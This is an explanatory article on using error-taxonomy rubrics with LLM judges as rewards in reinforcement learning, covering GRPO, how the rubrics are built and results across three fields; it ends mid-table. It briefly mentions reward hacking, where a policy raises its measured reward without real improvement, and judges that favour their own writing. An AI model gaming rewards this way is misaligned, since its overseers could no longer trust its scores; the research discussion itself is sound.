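# Error-taxonomy rubrics for LLM judges as rewards in reinforcement learning

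## Rewards, judges and rubrics

An error-taxonomy rubric is a checklist of the mistakes that language models make in a particular field, such as geometry or chemical engineering. A second language model, the judge, checks a piece of reasoning against the list and passes it only if it finds none of the mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the judge's pass or fail can serve as the reward, the number that determines which behaviour training strengthens. This is useful because a judge can work where no answer key exists. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) built such checklists from failed reasoning and used them to provide rewards for training models.

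### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning usually starts with a language model that already writes passable answers. The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, such as a geometry problem, the policy writes several answers, which differ because a language model picks each next word partly by chance. Each answer comes with a reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its final answer. A reward function gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with new prompts. The policy learns only from the scores of its own attempts and is never given a worked solution to copy.

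The algorithm that matters most here is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits its popularity to the success of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. GRPO scores each answer against the other answers to the same prompt. If the policy writes $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

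$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. A positive advantage makes the answer likelier and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to its size.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) both sample sixteen answers per prompt, a common choice. If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and four of the sixteen are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about +3.87, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. If all sixteen get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

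Some developers leave out the division. The objectives in *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot, and in the section on training agents in *GLM-5* (2026) use only the reward minus the group's mean. Either way, the calculation doesn't depend on where the reward came from, so a mistaken reward of 1 moves the policy as far as a deserved one.

### Where fixed checks stop

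The safest source of rewards is a fixed check. In mathematics, a program can compare the policy's final answer with a gold label (a trusted correct answer), and in programming, it can run the code against unit tests. Researchers call the resulting rewards verifiable rewards. The machine-learning writer Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that they are harder to exploit than a learned score, which is why developers can train on them for so long without the training going wrong.

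But many useful tasks have no answer to match. A question about chest pain has many acceptable replies, and a good one may have to ask something back, mention a warning sign and leave out a risky suggestion. Two good research reports on the same question may share hardly a sentence, so *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to search for evidence and write long reports, relies on a judge that goes through criteria one at a time. Matching fails for informal proofs for a different reason. When the task is to prove a stated theorem, the question already contains the last line of the proof, so a grader has to check the steps.

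Whether a task is verifiable can depend on how it is set up. If the policy writes its proof in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean, a program can accept or reject every step, and the reward becomes verifiable, though someone still has to make sure that the formal statement captures the intended theorem. A task that is verifiable in principle can also be non-verifiable on a given budget. Weir and colleagues trained a model on SWE-Bench, a collection of real software bugs with unit tests, but had no verifiable reward to compare with there because running the tests during training was too expensive.

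Even a reliable answer key that is easy to apply doesn't check the model's reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes "spurious reasoning", where a model reaches the correct answer by a flawed route. If the reward depends only on the final answer, such a response receives full reward.

### Asking a judge for one verdict

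For tasks with no fixed way to check an answer, the older solution was to learn a score from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they would choose. This requires many comparisons, and Gunjal and colleagues note that such reward models tend to rely on superficial features like length and formatting.

An LLM judge needs no extra training. Developers show an existing language model the question and the answer, and prompt it to evaluate the answer. In the simplest setup, the judge returns one overall verdict. Gunjal and colleagues used this setup in one of their comparison runs, asking for a rating from 1 to 10. Weir and colleagues also used it for comparison, but asked only whether the answer was likely to be correct.

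Such judges often agree with people, but they have known biases. Wolfe notes that they favour longer answers and their own writing, and that when comparing two answers they can be swayed by the order. They also do badly on problems they could not solve themselves. This last weakness matters most for training, because problems worth training on are often ones that models still get wrong.

Long reasoning traces are even harder to judge. Weir and colleagues note that language models often miss errors in these traces, and they cite earlier work in which small judges and judges not adapted to the field did especially badly. Part of the difficulty is that a reasoning model may try and abandon several approaches before it answers. The judge has to read thousands of words and distinguish harmless false starts from an error that makes the final answer wrong. Weir and colleagues hypothesize that a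 general-purpose model does this better when given a list of specific errors to look for than when simply asked to find whatever is wrong.

### From a verdict to a list

The word rubric comes from education, where graders use a rubric to know what to look for in an essay. For language models, Chen and colleagues define it as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, and say a judge should be able to check each criterion independently. They distinguish rubrics by granularity. With an analytic rubric, the judge scores a few dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, on a scale. An atomic rubric consists of small propositions, and the judge decides only whether each one holds.

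Rubrics also differ in how many inputs each one covers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this with probability notation. A constitution, which is a set of principles for all inputs, is written as a prior distribution over criteria, $P(\mathcal{R})$. A rubric for a single prompt $x$ comes from the conditional distribution $P(\mathcal{R} \mid x)$, and a rubric for a whole domain $\mathcal{D}$ comes from the coarser $P(\mathcal{R} \mid \mathcal{D})$. The error rubric is of this last kind. The notation is mainly a way to classify rubrics, and Shan and Shao caution that not every method performs Bayesian updating. Domain rubrics can be much longer than rubrics for single prompts. Gunjal and colleagues used 7 to 20 items for each prompt, while Weir and colleagues, in their first experiment, used a single rubric of about 250 items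 for each domain.

For error rubrics, the more important distinction is how an answer meets a criterion. It meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as advice to see a doctor or the date of a merger. It meets an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as a proof step that divides by a quantity that may be zero. Many rubrics use both. Gunjal and colleagues include "pitfall" items for common or risky errors, and phrase them so that avoiding the error earns credit.

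Every item in an error rubric describes a mistake, and a trace passes when no item applies to it, so the rubric is entirely absence-based. The items have to come from studying failures, because a good reference answer shows what a reply should contain but is a poor guide to how a model will go wrong. Chen and colleagues call rubrics distilled from past failure patterns "error-inductive", and cite the work of Weir and colleagues as an example. That label describes where the criteria come from, not how an answer satisfies them, so an error-inductive rubric could still be a list of things to include. The method of Weir and colleagues is both error-inductive and absence-based.

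### From constitutions to rewards

Language models were judging answers against written principles before rubrics were used to train reasoning. In Constitutional AI, published in 2022 by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, people write general principles, and a language model uses them to criticise and compare answers, producing feedback that trains the model. Shan and Shao treat it as the pioneer of rubric-guided training. They also mention Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method that used plain-language safety rules directly in the reward. Wolfe explains that developers can change the rules by editing a document instead of collecting a new set of human preferences.

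Inverse constitutional AI reversed the procedure. Findeis and colleagues started with annotators' existing preferences and derived principles that would explain them. Weir and colleagues describe their work as an extension of this task to domains with right and wrong answers. They start with failed traces instead of preferences and derive a list that describes bad reasoning.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) falls between the two. Gunjal and colleagues had a strong language model use reference answers to write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science. They then used a judge's rubric-based scores as the reward in GRPO. In this setup, an answer key is a special case of a rubric, with one item that a program can check.

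The actual history was less orderly than this line of descent. Wolfe thinks it is hard to credit rubrics to any single paper, because people gradually made their instructions to judges more detailed, until the instructions amounted to rubrics.

By 2026, developers were using rubric rewards to train large models, mostly alongside fixed checks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek prepares training data with rubrics and uses the policy itself as the judge, improving its judging and answering together. DeepSeek reports "highly robust scoring", but the concern that models favour their own writing applies most directly when the judge shares its parameters with the policy. Moonshot similarly trains Kimi K2.5 with rule-based rewards where solutions are verifiable and judge models for general-purpose tasks. It uses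 several alternative rubrics, partly to limit reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it should measure.

GLM-5 takes an approach similar in spirit to an error rubric, though it doesn't describe one. It combines rules, learned reward models and judge models. Its general training aims first to reduce the rate of errors, including logical inconsistencies, factual inaccuracies and failures to follow instructions, and then to polish the responses.

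Other work mixes sources of reward more freely. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a router sends each of an agent's attempts to rule checks, rubric scoring or both, and converts the result to a reward of 0 or 1. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) covers separate training runs on five datasets. The reward comes from a judge model with a rubric or an expert's answer for four of them, and from hidden tests for the fifth. In a small demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), with a few hundred prompts, the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps, but *AgentOmnia* describes computing such rewards as a main bottleneck once training grows.

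### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge that supplies rewards can go wrong in two directions. It can mark a sound trace as wrong, a false alarm, or mark a flawed trace as right, a missed error. Imagine 100 traces, of which 70 reach the correct final answer and 30 do not, and a rather lenient judge:

| | Judge marks it correct | Judge marks it incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 63 | 7 (false alarms) | 70 |
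| Incorrect traces | 18 (missed errors) | 12 | 30 |

The judge classifies 75 of the 100 traces correctly. It marks 90% of the correct traces as correct (63 of 70), but its specificity, the share of incorrect traces it marks as incorrect, is only 40% (12 of 30). Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, here 65%. Averaging them stops the more common kind of trace from dominating the result. A judge that approved every trace would classify 70 of the 100 correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

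Missed errors are especially harmful on hard problems. Suppose all sixteen answers in a GRPO group are wrong and the judge passes one of them. With an answer key, that prompt would have provided no training signal. With the judge, the passed answer gets an advantage of +3.87 and is reinforced as strongly as a lone correct answer would be.

Specificity and recall depend on which class researchers call positive. This varies between papers, so their figures may not be directly comparable. Weir and colleagues define their measures with correct traces as positive, so specificity is the share of incorrect traces the judge catches, and recall is the share of correct traces it accepts. In their introduction, however, they attribute their method's gains to better "error recall", which is the same quantity as specificity but named as if incorrect traces were positive. (Their printed formula for balanced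 accuracy also has a mistake in one denominator, though they describe it correctly in words.) The meaning of "false positive" changes too. It is a missed error if correct traces are the positive class, but a false alarm if incorrect traces are.

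## Building an error taxonomy from failed reasoning

Weir and colleagues build each rubric from problems with known answers. One model attempts the problems, and a second model examines every failed attempt, identifies what went wrong and describes the error so that a judge can check for it later. The procedure is the same for mathematics, coding and chemical engineering, except for the problems and the model's attempts at them.

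### From a failed trace to a checklist item

The input is a set of examples

$$S = \{(q_i, o_i, t_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

where $q_i$ is a problem, $o_i$ is its correct solution, $t_i$ is the trace a model wrote, and $y_i$ is 1 if the model's final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The output is a rubric $\Phi$, a set of items that each describe one error. A judge then uses the rubric to predict the mark of a new trace $t$ without seeing any solution:

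$$h_\Phi(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if no item in } \Phi \text{ applies to } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Weir and colleagues want the list to include only "catastrophic" errors, which very probably make the final answer wrong, because a trace fails if it matches even one error on the list. They would leave out a clumsy step that doesn't affect the answer.

For example, suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by both 4 and 6. The right answer is 83, the number of multiples of 12. The model multiplies 4 by 6, counts the multiples of 24 and answers 41.

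The first step is to collect and grade traces. In their first experiment, Weir and colleagues sampled 450 to 800 problems in each domain and held out a fifth of them for testing. The mathematics and chemical engineering traces came from DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the final answers against the correct solution, using a prompt that framed the task as grading homework. The coding traces came from Claude 3.5 Haiku working on SWE-Bench with tools. Only the wrong traces are used in the next step, so the trace that answered 41 is kept.

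Next, a model compresses each trace to the steps that influenced the final answer, which removes abandoned attempts. If the model in the example had started listing multiples by hand, made a mistake and abandoned the list, the mistake would not have affected the answer of 41. An item about that mistake would later penalise harmless false starts.

The diagnosis comes after that. A model receives the compressed trace, the problem and the correct solution (where there is one), together with a sample item that shows the format. It has to say what in the trace could have produced the wrong answer, and to write each error as an item with three fields. The item below is an illustration and doesn't come from the published rubrics:

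| Field | Purpose | Illustrative content |
|---|---|---|
| Error description | States the mistake in fewer than 25 words | Concludes that a number divisible by two others is divisible by their product, although the two share a common factor. |
| Keyword | Picks out traces where the error could occur at all | Divisibility |
| Verification details | Tell the judge how to recognise the error | The trace shows divisibility by *a* and by *b*, then uses *ab* where it needs the least common multiple, without checking for common factors. |

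The keyword is deliberately broad, so that if it doesn't apply to a trace, the errors listed under it should be impossible there and the judge can skip them all. The verification details are narrow because the judge uses them to decide whether the error actually occurred. Each item also stays linked to the trace it came from, which the judge is given as an example when it checks new work.

The model writes keywords for one trace at a time, so it might give similar errors different keywords, such as "divisibility", "divisors" and "common multiples". In the last step, a model groups related keywords, which typically halves their number.

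### How long the list should be

For the first experiment this produced three rubrics:

| Domain | Training traces, right and wrong | Items | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 636 | 296 | 90 |
| Mathematics | 476 | 250 | 169 |
| Coding | 406 | 234 | 89 |

Mathematics has so many keywords because Weir and colleagues didn't merge them there. They considered merging unnecessary because the problems covered only calculus, geometry and number theory. As a result, a mathematical keyword brings up only one or two items on average.

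To test whether merging helps, they also ran the other two rubrics with the original keywords. Without merging, balanced accuracy fell from 67.7% to 58.1% in coding, but only from 71.2% to 70.2% in chemical engineering. The coding result is weak evidence for a general rule about keywords because the test set had only 73 traces. The published percentages correspond to 41 wrong traces and 32 right ones, so merging helped the judge catch four more wrong traces and accept three more right ones.

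They also tried shorter rubrics. The table gives the judge's balanced accuracy with each:

| Items in rubric | Chemical engineering | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 56.7% | 46.8% | 62.8% |
| 50 | 57.2% | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| 100 | 65.7% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| 150 | 65.7% | 49.5% | 60.9% |
| All | 71.2% | 58.6% | 67.7% |

The full list performs best in every domain. In chemical engineering, performance rises fairly steadily with list length, as expected if each extra item covers a few more failures. In mathematics the rise is uneven, and three of the four shorter lists perform worse than chance.

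In coding, unlike the other domains, accuracy falls as the list grows from 25 items to 100, and then recovers. Weir and colleagues suggest that a few items account for a large share of coding failures, which would explain why a short list does well, but not why a longer list rejects fewer traces. With 25 items, the judge rejected 31 of the 41 wrong traces and 16 of the 32 right ones. With all 234 items, it rejected 26 of the wrong traces and 9 of the right ones. If the short list is part of the long one, this drop means that either the judge applies an item differently depending on what else is on the list, or its verdicts vary a lot from run to run. In both cases, 73 traces are too few to use for choosing a rubric length.

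For their training experiments, Weir and colleagues built new rubrics from the failures of the model they were about to train, a Qwen model with four billion parameters. They built the coding rubric from 200 of its failed traces and skipped the compression step because the model's traces were short. Building new rubrics makes sense because a small model may well make mistakes that a list of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes would miss.

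### Taxonomies of agent failures

Chen and colleagues name only one other error-inductive rubric, which comes from a taxonomy for deep research agents. These agents answer a question by searching the web and reading sources over many steps. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) built this taxonomy for a verifier called DeepVerifier.

Wan and colleagues ran an open-source agent on 90 tasks. The runs averaged 33 steps and 8.2 million tokens, and slightly more than half ended in a wrong answer. Two members of the research staff compared each failed run with a human's solution to the same task and noted each point where the agent went wrong. On average, 63% of one annotator's error points matched the other's. The researchers merged the duplicates and kept everything else, so an error that only one annotator noticed counts as much as one that both noticed.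 This gave 555 error points, or about twelve per failed run.

Two annotators then grouped 50 of the points into provisional categories. Over several rounds they merged similar labels, dropped poor ones and made the definitions more precise, until they had five classes and thirteen subclasses. The largest class covers errors in finding sources, including consulting the wrong evidence and relying on generic searches. Reasoning errors come next, followed by misunderstanding the problem, errors in carrying out actions, and running out of steps.

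Wan and colleagues call this taxonomy "automatically constructed" in their abstract and "human-annotated" in their conclusion. The second description fits what they did. They used a model only after the taxonomy was finished, to compare new runs with it and propose questions to check.

Human annotation leaves some doubt about the categories. Annotators had to identify how the agent's run differed from the human's and then infer the reasons for the error. But an agent can reach the same facts by another route, so a difference is not always a mistake. Running out of steps is also more a symptom than a cause, since Wan and colleagues note that it often follows from earlier errors. The thirteen broad subclasses are useful for deciding where a verifier should look, but they are much less suited to failing an answer outright, because an agent that made a generic search may still have found the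 right source.

Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, left far more of the work to models. They trained a single agent on several interactive environments, including household tasks described in text, online shopping and database queries. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro name the behaviours in runs from a small model early in its training, which produced about 1,150 different names. A clustering program sorted these into about 194 groups, which a language model merged into 59 rubrics (here, single named behaviours) under 11 broader skills.

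The small model mostly failed, so this first list covered little good behaviour. Wang and colleagues added a second round with 100 runs from the small model and 100 from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 in each environment. The final vocabulary has 82 rubrics, which cover both desirable behaviours, such as revising a plan after a failure, and undesirable ones, such as repeating an action that has just failed. They then kept the list unchanged, because free naming had produced between 25 and 44 skills at different points in training, which made it impossible to compare runs.

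RISED takes its reward from the environments, not from this vocabulary. It uses a judge's tags to help decide which half of the runs to train on. It also adds descriptions of good behaviour to the prompt of a copy of the policy, then trains the policy to match the copy's word choices, and it includes frequent bad behaviours in later prompts as warnings. With a three-billion-parameter model, RISED achieved an average success rate of 54.2% across three environments, compared with 48.4% for ordinary GRPO, but it beat the strongest alternative method by only 1.2 percentage points.

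Wang and colleagues argue for keeping rubrics out of the reward because gaps in them do more harm there. A gap in a rubric that selects training data makes the selection a little worse, but a gap in one that sets the reward may give the policy no incentive to learn a behaviour that matters, or push it in the wrong direction. This argument applies to error rubrics too. In their failure prompt, Wang and colleagues tell the model to report the two to four most frequent bad behaviours and not to trace what caused the failure, though the most frequent mistake in a run isn't necessarily the one that ruined it.

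### The diagnosis is a guess

Weir and colleagues ask a model why a reasoning trace failed, but their procedure doesn't check whether the explanation is right. They tell the model that the trace failed and give it the correct solution for comparison, so it can probably always find some difference to report, whether or not that difference caused the failure.

*HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause of a failure more strictly, as the earliest step that could be replaced to let the model reach a correct result from there. In the divisibility example, replacing 24 with 12 would lead to 83, so the diagnosis passes this test. But each test requires new attempts at the rest of the problem and a way to tell whether they succeeded.

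Models have been poor at finding the decisive step in a failed run when their answers were checked against expert labels. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed agent runs in which experts had identified the step that made failure inevitable. Its default method found that step 30.3% of the time with the task's correct answer and 26.1% of the time without it. The best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reached 50.0%. Agent runs are long and involve several components, so a compressed mathematics trace with a worked solution is probably easier to diagnose. Still, the small gain from including the correct answer suggests that an answer key is much less useful for explaining why a run failed than for showing that it did.

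Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found a similar gap in school-level mathematics problems in eleven languages. A model and native speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.932, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.093, on whether the failure was of one particular kind, in which a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it.

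People could apply the category with some consistency, as two native speakers judging the same cases reached an agreement of 0.659. When Beesetty gave the model the speakers' instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group of speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, so most of the disagreement had come from the wording of the prompt. This supports the decision to give every rubric item explicit verification details, but it also means a different diagnosis prompt could have produced a noticeably different rubric.

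Half of the failures in Beesetty's data showed signs of more than one category. The program gave each failure a single label, so the order in which it tested the categories could move one category's share of failures from 26.4% to 76.4%. This problem mostly doesn't affect an error rubric, because any matching item fails the trace. It returns if someone uses the counts under each keyword to judge what a model is bad at.

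Automatic checks on a taxonomy can miss a bad diagnosis. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a pipeline much like that of Weir and colleagues. A model finds and labels the first major error in each failed answer, and further model calls group the labels. The pipeline produced 17 categories from about 7,000 failures by 83 models. To measure accuracy, a judge model was shown an error with its assigned category and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is easy to pass, and a mistaken diagnosis could pass it if the assigned category matched that diagnosis.

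Weir and colleagues tested their rubrics by having the judge apply each one to the traces it came from, this time without the solutions. The judge flagged only 44% of the wrong traces in coding, 43% in mathematics and 66% in chemical engineering. They conclude that the judge is bad at matching traces to rubric items. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also found models unreliable at assigning error labels from whole transcripts, especially fine-grained labels. But wrong diagnoses could also explain the low rates, because the judge can't find an error that was never in the trace. The test can't separate the two explanations, but a person could by checking a sample of the items against their source traces.

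### What gold labels are needed for

Diagnosis first requires gold labels to identify which traces failed. Collecting 200 failures takes about 220 labelled problems if the model gets 90% of them wrong, but 2,000 if it gets 10% wrong. Refreshing the rubric therefore takes more labelled problems as the model improves.

Errors in the labels also carry over into the rubric. Beesetty traced one cluster of supposed reasoning failures to the Bengali and Chinese translations of a benchmark, which omitted an essential clause from a problem. The models worked on the problem as translated, but the answer key was for the original, so the inspecting model recorded the mismatch as a reasoning flaw. In an error-rubric pipeline, a case like this could become an item that penalises sound reasoning, and the judge would keep applying it to new traces.

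Weir and colleagues found that a rubric did not improve a judge's balanced accuracy on about 600 philosophy and psychology questions, which was 56.7% with the rubric and 57.1% without it. They attribute this partly to mixing two fields with different kinds of error, and partly to having no simple way to label traces as correct or incorrect without asking experts. Unreliable labels would have distorted both the rubric and the test of it, so the result is weak evidence either way about whether error rubrics suit such subjects.

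### What could replace them

A panel of models could find the flawed steps. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has several models look for flawed steps independently, then combines their findings through a moderated debate or a single consolidating call. The paper tested judges on 200 competition-mathematics solutions that people had labelled step by step. It scored them by balanced F1, which is high only if a judge both catches flawed steps and passes sound ones. A jury of three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3, above Claude Opus 4.6 alone (73.7) but below GPT-5.4 alone (83.9).

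They also ran a jury without an answer key on 1,920 attempts at problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and compared its findings with the key afterwards. The jury found defects in 372 of the 384 attempts with wrong answers, but also in 505 attempts with right answers, so more than half of the attempts it flagged were correct. Some of those surely contain bad reasoning that didn't affect the answer, but such errors don't belong in a rubric of catastrophic errors. Defects that the jury called fatal were about fourteen times as common in attempts with wrong answers as in attempts with right ones, so a developer could build a rubric from the fatal defects alone.

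The jury's explanations also seem to be informative. When the original model tried the flagged problems again, it got 76.2% right with the jury's diagnoses and 71.2% when told only which steps were suspect. Wang and colleagues built a small taxonomy from such defects, but they present it as a demonstration, warn that the diagnoses are unvalidated, and note that another run could give slightly different labels. The problems also came from competition mathematics, which current models know well. In a field where all the jurors share a misconception, they would agree with each other and be wrong.

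Another approach is to create the failures. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which studies how models reason about security holes in software, pairs each of eight error classes with an operator that introduces that kind of error into a piece of reasoning. Whoever plants an error knows that the reasoning is flawed and why, whereas an answer key only shows whether the final answer is right. To check whether the eight classes match the errors models make, the study had three models describe, in their own words, the flaws in 3,000 pieces of reasoning. Of the 324 labels they used, 313 fitted the classes. That is good coverage, though it is easier to achieve with eight broad classes than with 250 specific items. Planting errors also requires sound reasoning to start from, and a planted error may be easier to spot than one a model makes naturally.

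A developer can also build a taxonomy from errors that have already been located, without using final answers. The taxonomy in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) starts from passages of agent runs marked as erroneous. Three models explain what is wrong with each passage, further steps group the explanations into types, and people adjust the boundaries between the types. This method suits long reports that have no single correct answer, but it still needs gold labels, because somebody has to mark the erroneous passages reliably.

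Correct answers from other models are a more limited substitute for a worked solution during diagnosis, since something else must first establish that they are correct. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues show these answers to the diagnosing model and find them especially useful when no full reference solution exists.

Outside these methods, Chen and colleagues list sources of criteria that don't depend on an answer key, including pairs of preferred and rejected responses, court judgments and patient outcomes. Patient outcomes come closest to a gold label because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the reasoning, but they arrive late and have many causes besides the advice given. Preferences are easier to collect, but a list of errors drawn from them describes what people dislike, which in a technical field may differ from what is wrong.

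The remaining option is to use experts. HealthBench has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 medical conversations, so 262 physicians had to write 48,562 criteria. An error rubric for a whole domain would require much less work from experts. They could mark a few hundred traces as sound or unsound, and a model could write the rubric items. The experts could also check the model's diagnoses while reviewing the failed traces.

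## Checking new reasoning against the taxonomy

A judge with a finished rubric can check reasoning that has no answer key. In Weir and colleagues' method, the judge makes a quick, broad pass and then examines a few items closely.

### Two passes over one trace

Suppose the policy has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 600 that are divisible by both 6 and 10. The right answer is 20, the number of multiples of 30. The policy multiplies 6 by 10, counts the multiples of 60 and answers 10. The judge isn't told the right answer.

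A model first compresses the trace, as it did when the rubric was built. In the first pass, the judge reads the compressed trace alongside the full list of keywords and tags it with every keyword that might be relevant, perhaps "divisibility" and "counting". In the second pass, it sees only the items under those keywords and decides which apply. One item, which describes multiplying two divisors that share a factor, applies here, so the trace fails. A trace that multiplied 4 by 9 should pass because the item's verification details require a common factor, and 4 and 9 have none.

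A single match fails a trace, however minor it looks and however many items the judge has checked. If the first pass leaves out the right keyword, the second can't find the error. For example, if the first pass picks the right keyword for 90% of flawed traces and the second recognises the error in 70% of those, the check catches 63% of flawed traces. Broad keywords reduce the number of missed errors, but every unnecessary keyword adds items that the judge may wrongly apply.

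### How small error rates add up

If the judge wrongly applies each item to a sound trace with probability $p$, and these mistakes are independent, then the chance that it rejects a sound trace after checking $n$ items is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The table shows how quickly this grows:

| Items checked | 0.5% false alarms per item | 2% per item | 5% per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 33% | 64% |
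| 250 | 71% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

With a false-alarm rate of 2% per item, a judge that checks 20 items rejects a third of sound traces, and one that checks 250 rejects nearly all of them. To keep wrongful rejections at 10%, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per item with 20 items and 0.04% with 250.

Filtering by keyword keeps $n$ small. The chemical engineering rubric has about 3.3 items per keyword, so the judge would check a trace with ten average keywords against about 33 items. At a 2% false-positive rate per item, it would wrongly reject about half of such traces. That is still a lot, but a judge with the whole list would reject almost all of them.

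A false-alarm rate of 2% is probably optimistic. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 cases in which people had decided whether a model's output met a single criterion. The best judge of long research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the best judge of coding runs, GPT-5.4, had 89.4%. People scored 94.5% and 90.5% on the same two tasks when measured against the final labels. If the judges erred equally often in both directions, their false-alarm rates would be about 5% and 11%. With 20 independent items, they would then wrongly reject 65% to 90% of sound outputs.

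A judge's mistakes on different items are not independent, so it wrongly rejects fewer traces than it would if they were. Many items in an error rubric overlap, so a judge that misreads one step may wrongly apply four items to it, but the trace still fails only once. The judge in Weir and colleagues' experiments rejected between 28% and 44% of the traces with right answers, far fewer than the 99% in the table. They don't report a run in which the judge applied the whole list at once, so we don't know how much of the difference is due to the keyword filter.

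The any-item rule also makes a judge look better at catching errors than it is. With 20 items and a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one, a third of flawed traces would fail even if none of their errors were on the list. A rise in specificity therefore shows that the judge has found the errors only if false alarms rise by less.

### Results in three fields

Weir and colleagues tested the check on the traces they had held out: 73 in coding, 124 in mathematics and 158 in chemical engineering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge with and without the rubric. Without it, the judge read the question and the full trace and was asked only whether the answer was correct. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

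| Field | Rubric | Balanced accuracy | Specificity (wrong traces caught) | Right traces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 56.1% | 12.2% (5 of 41) | 100% (32 of 32) |
| Coding | Yes | 67.7% | 63.4% (26 of 41) | 72% (23 of 32) |
| Mathematics | No | 53.8% | 16.1% (5 of 31) | 91% (85 of 93) |
| Mathematics | Yes | 58.6% | 61.3% (19 of 31) | 56% (52 of 93) |
| Chemical engineering | No | 67.9% | 77.7% (80 of 103) | 58% (32 of 55) |
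| Chemical engineering | Yes | 71.2% | 82.5% (85 of 103) | 60% (33 of 55) |

The coding result is the best of the three. Without a rubric, the judge approved 68 of the 73 traces, so its verdicts carried little information. With the rubric, it caught 21 more incorrect traces but also rejected nine correct ones. In chemical engineering, the judge was already strict without the rubric, which improved the totals by only six traces.

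In mathematics, the judge caught 14 more wrong traces with the rubric but also rejected 33 more right ones. Balanced accuracy still rose, but because three-quarters of the traces were right, the share classified correctly fell from 73% to 57%. The F0.5 score also fell, from 79.1 to 74.5 out of 100. This score combines the share of approved traces that are right with the share of right traces that are approved, and gives the first more weight. A judge that approved every mathematics trace would have scored 78.9, so the rubric did worse on this measure than no checking. In the other two fields F0.5 rose, from 52.6 to 62.5 in coding and from 58.2 to 63.7 in chemical engineering.

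The test sets are also small. Treating the two judges' results as independent gives the gain in balanced accuracy a standard error of roughly six points in each field. The coding gain of 11.6 points is about twice that, while the gains of 4.8 and 3.3 points in the other fields could easily be due to chance. Both judges marked the same traces, so a trace-by-trace comparison might be more precise. The experiment does clearly show that the rubric made a lenient judge much stricter in coding and mathematics.

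Weir and colleagues also tested whether five other prompts could match the rubric. The judge tended to approve any trace that seemed to have settled on an answer, so they tried hiding the last quarter of the trace, telling the judge that it was seeing only part of the reasoning, and asking whether the model should think longer before answering. Some of these prompts made the judge stricter, as the rubric had. One caught 73% of the wrong coding traces, more than the rubric did, but its balanced accuracy was 44.4%, below chance. None of the five beat the plain prompt's 56.1% in coding. In the other fields, the best of them came closer to the rubric, with 54.8% in mathematics and 69.7% in chemical engineering.

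So it is easy to make a judge stricter, and at least in coding, the rubric also made the judge better at telling correct reasoning from incorrect. In chemical engineering, the rubric's lead over the alternative prompts is 1.5 points, or about two traces.

### Compression and a second look

The judge with the rubric read compressed traces, while the judge without it read full ones. The comparison therefore mixes two changes. To see what compression contributed, Weir and colleagues also had the judge apply the rubric to uncompressed traces:

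| Field | No rubric, full trace | Rubric, full trace | Rubric, compressed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 56.1% | 49.1% | 67.7% |
| Mathematics | 53.8% | 52.7% | 58.6% |
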